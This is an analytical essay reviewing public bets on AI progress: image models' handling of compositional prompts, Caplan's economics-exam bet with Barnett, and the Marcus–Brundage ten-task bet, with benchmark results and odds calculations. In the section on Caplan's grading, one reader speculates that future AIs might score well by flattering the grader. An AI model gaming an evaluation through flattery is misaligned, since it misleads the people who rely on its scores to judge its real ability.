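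He then gave GPT-4o a prompt that nobody had discussed before, for a picture of a stage with five characters in a row, in a set order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Three more tries produced similar errors. GPT-4o also misread its own pictures when trying to identify what was wrong with them.

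This prompt from Marcus has about fourteen elements, counting each object, attribute and relation as one, while Alexander's prompts have about seven each. If a model gets each element right 94% of the time, independently of the others, it will draw a seven-element scene correctly about 65% of the time and a fourteen-element scene about 42% of the time. Some of the difference between the two men's results therefore comes from length alone.

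But length doesn't explain all of it. Such a model would pass all five of Alexander's prompts on the first try about 11% of the time, and fail Marcus's prompt four times in a row about 11% of the time. The chance of both is about 1 in 80, and no other success rate makes it much higher. The details in Marcus's prompt were therefore probably harder in themselves. Most dogs in photographs have four legs and most bicycles have wheels, so to draw anything else, a model has to depart from the usual pattern in its training images.

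Marcus was also looking for failures. He wrote that he had found half a dozen in less than an hour, which is good evidence that they were easy to find. But we can't infer from this how often GPT-4o would fail on prompts that weren't chosen to make it fail.

### Did GPT-4o already know the prompts?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so outsiders can't search it for images of ravens with keys. They can instead test whether the model does better on the public prompts than on new ones that are equally hard. Marcus compared public prompts with new ones and concluded that the model did worse on the new ones. But most of his new prompts were also harder, so the comparison can't show whether the model did worse because they were new or because they were harder.

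One of Marcus's new prompts, about as hard as Alexander's, asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. By Marcus's own account, GPT-4o got it right. A reader of Alexander's essay also altered two scenes that Marcus had used against Imagen in 2022, changing the colors and shapes in a pile of blocks and asking for a horse riding a cowboy instead of an astronaut. ChatGPT drew both correctly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander called it trivial to show that GPT-4o succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty, and linked to an example. These are a handful of pictures, and nobody recorded a failure rate, but they all suggest that the success wasn't limited to the original five prompts.

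Marcus had published some evidence against contamination a few weeks earlier, in *Image generation* (June 2025). He tried Google's new Imagen 4 on the horse riding an astronaut, a prompt he had made famous three years before, and it failed four times out of four. It also failed on a pile of colored blocks that he had discussed in 2022. If publicity were enough to get a prompt fixed, Google would probably have fixed these. OpenAI may have behaved differently, but it seems unlikely that GPT-4o succeeded on the bet's prompts by memorizing the answers.

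### Alexander's reply

Alexander thought his essay had already dealt with all of Marcus's objections except contamination. He pointed to a passage about one of his own failed attempts, in which he had asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. The image wasn't quite right, because readers noticed that the raven was standing on a shoulder that wasn't attached to the fox's body.

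The two men largely agreed about what GPT-4o could draw. It managed moderately complicated scenes and failed on harder ones, as Alexander had said before Marcus did. But Alexander had not dealt with the objection about small samples, and "master" was a strong word for a system that had just failed his own test.

They disagreed about why it failed. Alexander compared the model to a person who hears a long description once and has to keep it all in mind. He had noticed that AI often fails at about the point where people do. For example, both could multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones. He thought that we call pattern matching "understanding" when the patterns are deep enough, and that AI differs from people in this by degree, even if the difference is large.

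Alexander admitted that the analogy has a weakness, because the model has access to the prompt the whole time. A person who can reread a description can draw it piece by piece, and Alexander accepted that a smart person can complete a prompt of any length. He expected models to catch up once they could plan, by drawing one part, checking the prompt and then drawing the next. One reader partly did this by hand, using Gemini to add a second bird on the fox's good shoulder and then remove the first.

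If Alexander is right, the models' accuracy should fall gradually as scenes get more complicated, and planning should help. If the models have a more basic problem with relations, as Marcus thinks, they should get certain kinds of relation wrong even in short prompts.

### Tests on random combinations

The most useful test for this question is *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, December 2025). It has 800 prompts that combine 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and the numbers two to seven, mostly at random. The shortest prompts have three elements (for example, two metal toys), and the longest have ten (for example, seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants). Human annotators checked a large sample of the pictures from eight models, element by element.

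The best model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the elements right but got everything right in only 35.8% of the pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image followed with 84.4% and 32.3%. On the original GenEval, a 2023 test whose prompts were shorter, much simpler and less strange, human annotators had given the same Google model 96.7%.

The 35.8% score for whole scenes is close to what independent errors on single elements would produce. A model that gets each element right 85.3% of the time would complete about 62% of the three-element scenes, 20% of the ten-element scenes, and 38% on average across all the lengths in the test. The whole-scene score therefore doesn't by itself show any special difficulty in putting the elements together, which supports Alexander's idea of a gradual limit.

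Two other results from Kamath and colleagues fit this explanation less well. On the longest prompts, the four models that the paper classes as state of the art completed almost no scenes. If their errors had been independent and had occurred at their overall rates, they would have completed roughly one in ten. The errors were also concentrated in certain kinds of element. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time, and the models also did badly at counting and at verbs such as "chasing". A survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), also lists counting and precise positioning as the weakest areas of even the best systems. A model that can draw a flamingo and a croissant almost perfectly but often puts them on the wrong sides of each other has trouble with relations, which are central to compositionality.

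### What GPT-4o's own scores show

Kamath and colleagues did not test the model that won Alexander's bet, but others have, usually under the name GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's name for the developer version. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) compared sample pictures from the model with those of rival models and found it very good at attributes, numbers, relations and complex scenes. In *SANEval* (2026), people rated how well its pictures matched the prompts, and it averaged 0.90 out of 1, with 0.93 for spatial relations and 0.97 for color.

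GPT-Image-1 did less well in crowded scenes. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced T2I-CoReBench, a test that packs many elements into each prompt and scores a picture by the share of those elements it gets right. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists GPT-Image-1's scores as 84.1% for scenes with many objects, 75.9% for many attributes and 72.7% for many relations, as judged by another AI model.

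Unlike Alexander's bet, these scores give partial credit. A model that gets 73% of relations right will get six in a row right only about 15% of the time. So GPT-Image-1 could get excellent average ratings and pass five seven-element prompts, yet fail Marcus's fourteen-element one.

A model's score can depend as much on the judge as on the prompts. The original GenEval uses older AI programs as judges. When Kamath and colleagues compared those programs with human annotators, they found that the programs scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 17.7 percentage points too low. As the pictures improved, they looked less like those the programs had learned from. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-1 scored only 0.61 on the original GenEval for attaching the right colors to two different objects. That looks like a serious failure of the kind Marcus describes, but it may partly reflect the judges.

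### Logic and deliberately hard prompts

By October 2026 researchers were testing much newer models. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and two open models on 509 prompts. The prompts described plain scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, so the models did not have to draw anything strange. The hard part was meeting conditions such as having a sphere behind every cube, or as many spheres as red objects. People marked the objects in all 3,887 pictures, and a logic program checked whether the conditions held.

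The best model scored 98% on conditions about a single object and 53% on the hardest class, those relating several objects. It met 84% of conditions given one at a time, but when a prompt combined three or six, it met them all in only 20% of pictures. If errors were independent, an 84% rate would give 59% for three conditions and 35% for six, so combining conditions lowered the score more than separate failures would explain. This gap is better evidence for Marcus than the whole-scene scores in GenEval 2.

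This test isn't conclusive, because finding an arrangement that meets six conditions at once is a small logic puzzle. A model may interpret each condition correctly and still fail to solve the puzzle before it starts drawing. Abraham and colleagues told the models to draw an empty scene when a prompt's conditions contradicted each other, but the best model did so for only 23% of those prompts. This too looks more like a failure to reason about the prompt than a failure to draw it.

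*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) went further, with 801 prompts written to find the limits of the best systems. Some test counting or arrangement, and others require calculation or outside knowledge. Examples include 23 dice that add up to 131 and a compass needle that points at the setting sun. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. Google's Nano Banana Pro, the best of the image models, passed 23.9%. GPT-Image-1 passed 5.2%, and OpenAI's later releases rose from 6.0% to 10.2% and then to 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5. Because *GenOlympiad* uses deliberately difficult prompts, its figures don't measure how often the models fail on ordinary requests. They do show steady improvement on tasks that GPT-Image-1 almost always failed.

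Hu and colleagues also came close to testing Alexander's prediction about planning. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it. The overall pass rate rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts that required a calculation, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, presumably because the language model worked out the answer first, but on spatial and three-dimensional prompts it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

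GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, 40.5%, by writing a program that drew the picture instead of generating the image directly. Alexander could count this as planning. Marcus could also cite the result as support for his view, since he has long wanted to combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, and a program that places each object at explicit coordinates is a form of symbol manipulation.

Neither Kamath and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues compared the models' scores with those of people drawing the same scenes, so Alexander's analogy with human memory is still untested. Researchers could test it fairly easily by reading each prompt aloud once to some people, letting others keep the text, and asking everyone to arrange ready-made cut-outs, so that drawing skill didn't matter. If the models' errors resembled those of the people who heard the prompt once, the analogy would look much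 stronger.

New prompts also don't stay new for long. The original GenEval is now so familiar that *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports using GenEval 2 partly to avoid contamination and tuning to the older test. For the same experiments, the researchers made 50,000 practice prompts for GenEval 2 and kept its 800 official prompts out of training. A model trained this way has still been trained on similar prompts, so a higher score may not carry over to a different kind of prompt, such as one for a one-armed person on a stage. The cleanest design would keep certain combinations out of the training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) does this to test whether models can label images of simple shapes, but nobody outside the companies can do it with the companies' image models.

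### The offer of a bet for the end of 2027

Marcus ended his reply with an open letter that offered Alexander another bet. He predicted that failures "evident even to a teenager" would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in large language models. He named no stake, odds, judge or threshold. Alexander had closed his essay by inviting people who disagreed with him to bet, but he answered the criticism in *Open Thread 390* without mentioning Marcus's offer.

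Accepting it as worded would have been risky for him. Marcus set no limit on the length of a prompt, and any system will fail if the prompt is long enough. "Easy to find" is also a weaker condition than it sounds. Suppose a model draws 95% of reasonable prompts correctly, and a critic tries a new one every 30 seconds. The critic will see about six failures in an hour, roughly as many as the half-dozen Marcus found in 2025.

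A fairer version would still let a critic search for failures, but would restrict the prompts. The two sides could agree on a maximum of, say, ten elements per prompt and require that ordinary people be able to arrange the scene correctly from the description. The critic would have an hour to find six prompts that the best model fails four times out of four, as GPT-4o failed the stage prompt. A model that fails a prompt 5% of the time has about a 1 in 160,000 chance of failing it four times in a row, so finding six such prompts would be evidence of a lasting weakness rather than occasional slips. A panel that didn't know what was at stake could judge the pictures.

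Alternatively, the bettors could measure reliability on prompts that nobody had picked. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) describes a system that continually generates new prompts, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test, though the results still depend on the judge. With 100 such prompts, one picture each and a pass mark of 80, a model with a true success rate of 90% would pass more than 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 70% only about 2%. This would be a good test of Alexander's claim of mastery but a poor one of Marcus's prediction, because a model could pass easily and still have weak points that a determined critic could find in minutes.

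Either version would also have to specify whether a system may rewrite the prompt, check its own picture or draw by writing code. Marcus blames the failures on language models themselves, so he might not accept a win by a system that avoided those failures by using other tools.

Under the loose wording, Marcus was in a strong position in October 2026, when the best image model still failed about three-quarters of the GenOlympiad prompts. The outcome of the stricter search is less clear, because many of those prompts are hard only in that they require arithmetic or world knowledge, and a bet about compositionality would have to exclude them.

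## The Caplan–Barnett bet on economics exams

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett that AI would not be able to earn A's consistently on his economics midterms by early 2029. Unlike Alexander's image prompts, the exams already had an answer key, a grading scale and a class of students for comparison.

The bet began when Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok claimed that AI could already outperform most of their economics students. Caplan gave ChatGPT his fall 2022 midterm in labor economics and predicted a C-, his usual grade for students who repeat slogans without much understanding. He reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that it scored 31 out of 100. One question was whether licensing mechanics would definitely raise their wages if the quality of their work stayed the same. Caplan's answer was yes, because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics, but ChatGPT answered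 no and got zero.

Caplan suspected that enthusiasts were showing off only the best AI output. He had already found that DALL-E could not draw simple panels for his graphic novel. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett saw the AI's earlier D on the midterm as amazing progress, since ten years before, programs could barely make sense of English. Barnett had bet on slower progress the previous April, but this time he bet in AI's favor.

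### The terms

By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan grades it on the scale he uses for his students. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A or A- on at least five of the six.

Each man staked $500. Barnett paid his share in January 2023, and Caplan keeps it if the AI falls short. Caplan did not state that Barnett would get his own $500 back along with his winnings, but otherwise Barnett could at best break even. If death or incapacity prevents either man from meeting the terms, Caplan's heirs keep the money.

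If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they both accept, who can replace the exam with the next most recent midterm. If more than four exams are replaced, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his $500 back.

Because Barnett paid six years early, he needed a better than 50% chance of winning to break even. If he could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, his $500 would have grown to about $633, so he would have needed about a 63% chance of collecting $1,000. Caplan wrote that they had adjusted the terms to compensate Barnett for expected inflation, but did not explain how.

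An AI with a 50% chance of an A on each exam, independently of the others, would have only about an 11% chance of earning the at least five A's out of six required for Barnett to win. It would need about a 74% chance on each exam to have an even chance of winning the bet for him.

### What the base rate can support

Caplan bet mainly because of his rough estimate that 95% of new technologies fail to live up to their promoters' claims. That estimate is a sensible starting point for someone who knows little about a particular technology, but the bet was about exam grades. An AI could get straight A's and have little effect on the economy, or transform an industry without being able to write the answers Caplan wants.

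Forecasters should adjust even a base rate for the right event when they have evidence about the case at hand. A 5% chance of success is odds of 19 to 1 against, so evidence that is 19 times as likely if the technology will succeed as if it will fail raises the chance to 50%. A reader of Caplan's announcement pointed out that someone who always relies on the base rate will be right at least 95% of the time but miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore. In January 2023 Caplan had one score from one model, which could not show how fast AI was improving. Barnett considered ten years of improvement in language models, which was more relevant to a forecast for 2029.

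Caplan did not need to be close to 95% sure of winning to accept an even-odds bet, and he did expect AI to improve somewhat. He later wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If those are his forecasts, he expected AI to reach about the 50% success rate at which Barnett has an 11% chance of winning.

### GPT-4's two A's

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a reader, Collin Gray, used it to retake the midterm. Caplan gave its answers 73 out of 100 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. An A began at 60, and 73 would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

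GPT-4 did best when a question asked what someone had written. It got full marks on two true-or-false questions about the views of the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg. On the other four true-or-false questions, which required economic reasoning, it got 21 points out of 40. It again missed that licensing would raise mechanics' wages, though its explanation earned 3 points this time.

Caplan had posted the exam and his answers online in January, so he wondered whether GPT-4 had trained on them. Friends assured him that its training data was not that recent. OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so the model probably existed before Caplan and Barnett made their bet. If so, Caplan was betting against an ability AI already largely had, much as Vitor may have been with Imagen.

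To settle the question of data contamination, Caplan gave GPT-4 an exam from a new undergraduate course on economic problems and public policy. He had never taught the course before, so it had no earlier exams, and he told The Guardian that he had never discussed this one on the internet. In early April, Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, on an exam where an A began at 50.

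The exam had never been online, so GPT-4 could not have memorized the answers. It may well have been trained on material the exam drew on, such as Caplan's essay on unpaid internships, which was mentioned in one question. But students are supposed to read that material too, so this is closer to studying than to cheating.

Winning the bet required A's on five of six exams, so two A's did not settle it. An AI with only an even chance of winning would get A's on two given exams about 54% of the time. Barnett had given GPT-4 a 66 on a separate attempt at the labor exam, and he was not yet sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win.

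### A winning streak in danger

Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him. He did not concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. For Barnett to have the other 85–90%, an AI would need roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), the interviewer told Caplan that an AI had already earned A's on five of his six exams. GPT-4 had actually taken only two. Caplan did not correct the interviewer, but said he would probably lose the bet.

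Caplan had won all 23 of his bets that had come due by then (Barnett counted 24). When he had won 20 out of 20, he argued on Econlib that someone who wins ten bets out of ten almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment. But Caplan also chooses which bets to make. He told The Guardian that he looks for people who make exaggerated claims and almost always bets "against drama". A person who only accepts bets he is 95% likely to win has about a 31% chance of winning 23 in a row. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a statistics blog, discusses Caplan's record after warning that we hear about some bets and not others, and that people may bet to make a point rather than to make money.

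The streak is good evidence that Caplan can spot exaggeration, but weaker evidence that he could forecast AI. A single loss wouldn't discredit his base rate either. If 95% of such claims are false, someone who bets against all of them should lose about one bet in twenty. According to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), he wrote in 2020 that he would almost surely lose eventually, because he was going to keep betting.

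Caplan changed his view of AI's abilities more than his view of its economic effects. He told The Guardian that he now expected larger economic effects, sooner. But he had originally expected so little that he thought the effects could be ten times as large and still not be huge. He pointed out that reliable calls to Europe came about 80 years after the first telephones.

As of October 2026, Caplan does not appear to have run the six-exam test, conceded the bet or paid Barnett. When he announced a separate bet with Greg Colburn in April 2026, Caplan said that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but did not mention the exams. In early 2025, Manifold traders gave him a 7% chance of winning the bet with Barnett.

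Neither man has much reason to hurry. Caplan is holding Barnett's money, and inflation reduces the value of what he may have to repay. Barnett gets only one attempt at each exam and can expect better models if he waits.

### One professor's marks

Caplan knows which answers an AI wrote, and he saves $500 if it does badly. He acknowledged after the first test that his grading was not double-blind and that readers might suspect him of bias. But he later gave GPT-4 two A's, which made him look likely to lose. Barnett, who stood to gain from a high mark, gave GPT-4 seven points fewer than Caplan had.

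Caplan and Barnett graded different answers, so their totals are not directly comparable. But on one question about immigration and trade, GPT-4 gave nearly the same answer both times. It claimed that American and Mexican workers would produce more if they specialized, though in its example they made more steel and fewer meals. Caplan gave this answer 15 points out of 20 and Barnett gave it 9. Barnett's total was only six points above the cutoff for an A, so a difference like this could determine whether an exam near the cutoff gets an A.

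Caplan also expects some agreement with his own views. One question on the new exam was whether an effective altruist should fund a universal basic income (UBI) or an experiment on one. GPT-4 answered that a UBI might be a poor use of the money but that an experiment could provide useful evidence. Caplan took off five of 15 points, partly because the answer missed what he considered the real purpose of an experiment, to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. A reader objected that he was deducting points for political disagreement. Another wondered whether future AIs would try to score well by flattering the grader.

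Students who have attended Caplan's lectures know what he is looking for, but GPT-4 had to infer it. This made its high score more impressive, though a lower score would not necessarily have shown a weaker grasp of economics.

The right of appeal is only a partial remedy. An economist can exclude an exam but cannot raise the AI's grade, and Barnett must notice a problem before he can appeal. Caplan could instead mix the AI's answers with his students' and have a second economist grade them all without seeing names. The grader might still recognize an AI's style, especially if its answers began with an apology for being unable to draw diagrams, as GPT-4's did.

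### Landsburg's exam

GPT-4's success also depended on whose exam it took. In the same week that Caplan reported its top score, it failed an exam by Steven Landsburg, the economist whose views it had summarized so well for Caplan. Landsburg (2023), in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, gave it 4 points out of 90 on nine questions from recent final exams in his second-year course at the University of Rochester. The older ChatGPT had scored zero, and Landsburg put his students' median score at around 75%.

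In one exam question, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. The task was to say which fruit someone should buy if they like both equally and care about society as a whole. In a competitive market, the price equals the cost of producing one more unit, while a monopolist charges more than that cost. If the prices are equal, the apple must be cheaper to produce, so buying it uses fewer resources. GPT-4 instead recommended the pear on the grounds that competitive markets are efficient.

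Landsburg's questions trap people who repeat a textbook rule without checking whether it applies. One of his readers called them brainteasers and thought many PhD economists would miss some of them. Landsburg's students had also practiced on a lot of similar homework, so the comparison with their 75% was somewhat unfair to GPT-4.

Readers found mistakes in the exam too. Landsburg had miscalculated a monopoly price and omitted the assumption that all visitors to an amusement park were identical. He accepted both corrections but left GPT-4's score unchanged because its answers had gotten the economics wrong. In one answer, a monopolist set its price equal to its cost, as a competitive firm would.

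GPT-4 correctly chose the apple when one reader told it to consider only this purchase, avoid generalizing about market structure and calculate step by step. Landsburg suspected that it had found his answer online, but the reader replied that it had no web access. Because the prompt had steered GPT-4 away from the trap, its success showed that it could do the reasoning, but not that it would do so without such guidance.

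ChatGPT did much better on a more conventional test, a standardized American one that mainly covers introductory economics, as Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023) reported in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*. In the spring of 2023, bets on that test, Caplan's midterms and Landsburg's finals could therefore have led to very different conclusions about AI. Barnett thought AI would master Landsburg's exams as well. He offered to bet Landsburg at even odds that, before 2028, an AI would be able to earn an A on them more than 75% of the time.

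A year later, Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024) reported that Anthropic's model, by many accounts the best at the time, still did badly on some of Landsburg's questions. The post's version of the fruit question swapped the apples and pears, so a model that had only memorized "buy the apple" would have been wrong.

Both tests came before OpenAI's o1 and other models trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4 could solve the fruit problem when told to work through it carefully, so these later models may do much better on Landsburg's exam. There does not seem to be a published retest with any of them.

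## The Marcus–Brundage bet on ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published the terms of a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a film to making a scientific discovery. If AI can do at least eight by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

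Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years there, most recently as senior advisor for AGI readiness. He expects very rapid progress, though Marcus and Brundage write that he isn't sure that pace is ideal and thinks there should be "brakes". He is only loosely a scaling proponent in this bet, because the terms allow any kind of AI. Brundage could win with a system that combined deep learning with symbol manipulation, as Marcus has long recommended.

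### The terms

The two men took the tasks from Marcus's earlier offers, including the tests he had proposed to Elon Musk in 2022. They left out physical tasks such as cooking, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. An AI would have to:

1. watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, explain the characters' motives, and summarize it without spoilers or invented details
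2. read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions about them
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations (invented facts)
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world
5. write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together
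7. write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
10. translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check

The AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage expected that ordinary adults could do four of the ten tasks, that human experts could do another two, and that the remaining four would be at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

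The terms allow more than one AI system to be used, but not ten completely separate ones. Systems may be tailored to some extent, on the grounds that nobody writes a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. The tailoring must have a reasonable cost, and no system may be built entirely for one task. The terms don't specify a maximum number of systems.

A panel of judges, whom both men must approve, will decide the result. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They must determine whether each task was technically feasible for an AI by the deadline at a modest cost, even if nobody had tried it. The terms suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

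This last rule avoids a problem with the Barnett–Besiroglu bet, in which AI could miss a milestone because nobody ran the test. But the judges must then decide what would have happened if someone had tried. Trying all ten tasks at the full allowance would take $10 million of computing and 100 person-weeks of work, far more than the $22,000 at stake. Unless a company pays for the tests, the judges will have to rely on results published for other reasons.

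Marcus and Brundage later amended two tasks. They clarified that the biographies and obituaries should match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. They also made the proof task easier after Daniel Litt, a mathematician, raised concerns with Ernest Davis, who had framed it. The AI now has to translate only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that it can trace back to such libraries with limited extra reading. They had not yet set a page limit for this reading. To pass, the AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, although the judges have the final say.

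### What the odds require

Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even on average. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89% chance on each to have a 91% chance of doing at least eight. If all ten succeeded or failed together, it would need 91% on each. Correlation between the tasks therefore makes little difference to how confident he has to be about each task.

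The tasks are not equally hard, however. Brundage can still win if AI fails two of them, but three demand work that could win a major prize. If AI fails all three, he loses even if it does the other seven. If AI were certain to do those seven, and the outcomes of the three hardest tasks were independent, it would need a 55% chance on each of the three for Brundage to break even.

Brundage's position looks much worse under more modest assumptions. If AI has a 95% chance on each of the seven other tasks and a 20% chance on each of the three prize tasks, he wins about 37% of the time. Lowering the threshold from eight tasks to seven would raise that to about 83%. One of Marcus and Brundage's readers, who asked to join the bet on Marcus's side, was willing to lower the threshold to seven or even six.

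Both men also promised to donate their own stakes whatever happens. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but he chooses the charity. He therefore risks only the difference between the good he thinks the money would do at his favorite charity and at Marcus's. If he thinks Marcus's charity does 80% as much good per dollar, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning gains him $400, compared with each man giving to his own favorite. The break-even probability is still 91%, but the smaller stakes give him less reason to estimate his chances carefully.

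The odds are almost no evidence of what Marcus believed. He breaks even with about a 9% chance of winning, so he could have accepted the bet while expecting to lose. He and Brundage added a note to the terms, perhaps because some readers had concluded that he did. In it, they explain that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and test views Brundage had already stated, and they advise readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Marcus's other forecasts show that he expected to win.

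In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus also favored Marcus, collectively giving him an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. At those probabilities, a fair bet would have required Marcus to stake almost $5 for every $1 from Brundage, but Brundage staked $10 for every $1 from Marcus.

With such a large disagreement, either result would be informative. If Brundage's probability was exactly the break-even 91%, he would outscore the Metaculus forecasters by log₂(0.91/0.17), or about 2.4 bits, if he won, and trail them by log₂(0.83/0.09), or about 3.2 bits, if he lost. Christiano stood to gain only an eighth of a bit if no AI won a gold medal. But Brundage may have offered generous odds partly to make a public point, so his real probability could have been lower than 91%.

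### Films, novels, obituaries and games

To understand a film, an AI has to combine dialogue, pictures and timing. In spring 2026, a report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found that AI still had trouble understanding video, according to *Отчет Стэнфорда*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua. The best models could reach gold-medal level on olympiad mathematics but read an analog clock correctly only about half the time. This is a reason to doubt that they could follow a visual joke, but it isn't a test of film comprehension. Much of a film's plot is in its dialogue, and a small team could presumably build a tool that gives an AI the subtitles and descriptions of the pictures.

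The judges will also have to allow for questions that people can't answer. One reader had spent the holidays arguing about how much of a Nazi sympathizer the Baroness in *The Sound of Music* is meant to be, and people who had seen the film more than five times still couldn't say. An unsigned reply, apparently from one of the bettors, said that they weren't expecting machines to be magic, and that a great answer would be that it is hard to say, followed by considerations on each side.

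The novel task is probably the easiest of the ten, since it needs only text. The bet requires new books and forbids the AI to read reviews, which removes most of the risk of data contamination. A reader suggested having the AI read a new murder mystery and identify the killer and the method. The judges would then have a definite answer to check, but this test would be harder than the one in the bet's terms, because many attentive readers guess wrong.

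The obituary task presumably allows sources and forbids claims that no reliable source supports, though its awkward wording led one reader to wonder how an AI could avoid hallucinations without any sources. Even a low error rate would cause trouble. If an obituary makes 60 factual claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 45% of obituaries will contain an error. However, the terms exclude only "obvious" hallucinations, and newspapers sometimes have to correct their obituaries too. Writing a good obituary may be harder than avoiding errors, because good obituaries often use interviews with people who knew the subject.

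ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well an AI handles unfamiliar game-like environments. The AI gets no instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of these environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains the difference. The standard setup removes the model's reasoning after every move so evaluators can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The custom setup lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves, as a person would remember what they had just tried. With the custom setup, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

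The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, but the higher one is more relevant to this bet because Marcus and Brundage asked what is feasible with some tailoring, and letting a player remember its own thoughts is a mild form of tailoring. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the test's organizers stress that its puzzles are closed and deterministic, so the same move always has the same effect. Many video games also involve chance, quick reactions or moving around a three-dimensional world. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence for the part of the task about solving original puzzles, but weaker evidence that it could learn "almost any" new game.

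### Legal briefs, long programs and proofs

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra quoted Niko Grupen, the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal AI company and OpenAI customer. He said that Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does", noticing unsupported assumptions and turning gaps in the record into positions for a draft. His endorsement doesn't include a count of invented cases.

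Marcus and Brundage allow no invented cases. If a brief cites 30 cases and the AI invents one citation in 100, about 26% of its briefs will contain a fake. At one in 1,000, about 3% will. A program could catch most of these by looking up every citation before anyone saw the brief. Another reader expected a similar program, a "reality interrogation wrapper" that corrects the AI before it answers, to make the obituary and legal tasks feasible. The terms seem to permit this. But checking that a case supports the argument is harder than looking it up, and the judges would still need lawyers to tell them whether the brief was persuasive.

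Another reader noticed that the terms set no required success rate. An AI can produce one legal brief without a fake case by luck, so the bet "seems open to cherry picking". The objection applies less to the code and novel tasks, whose wording includes "reliably", and not at all to the proof task, which now has a fixed test. The judges could address it for legal briefs by asking for 100 briefs on cases they had chosen.

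The code task has a different gap, because programs of the same length can vary greatly in difficulty. A reader pointed out that an operating system kernel or a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of Substack, the site where the bet appeared. The same reader estimated that ten thousand lines of Prolog can express hundreds of times as much logic as ten thousand lines of Cobol. AI would therefore have the best chance of passing with a long, repetitive program in a wordy language.

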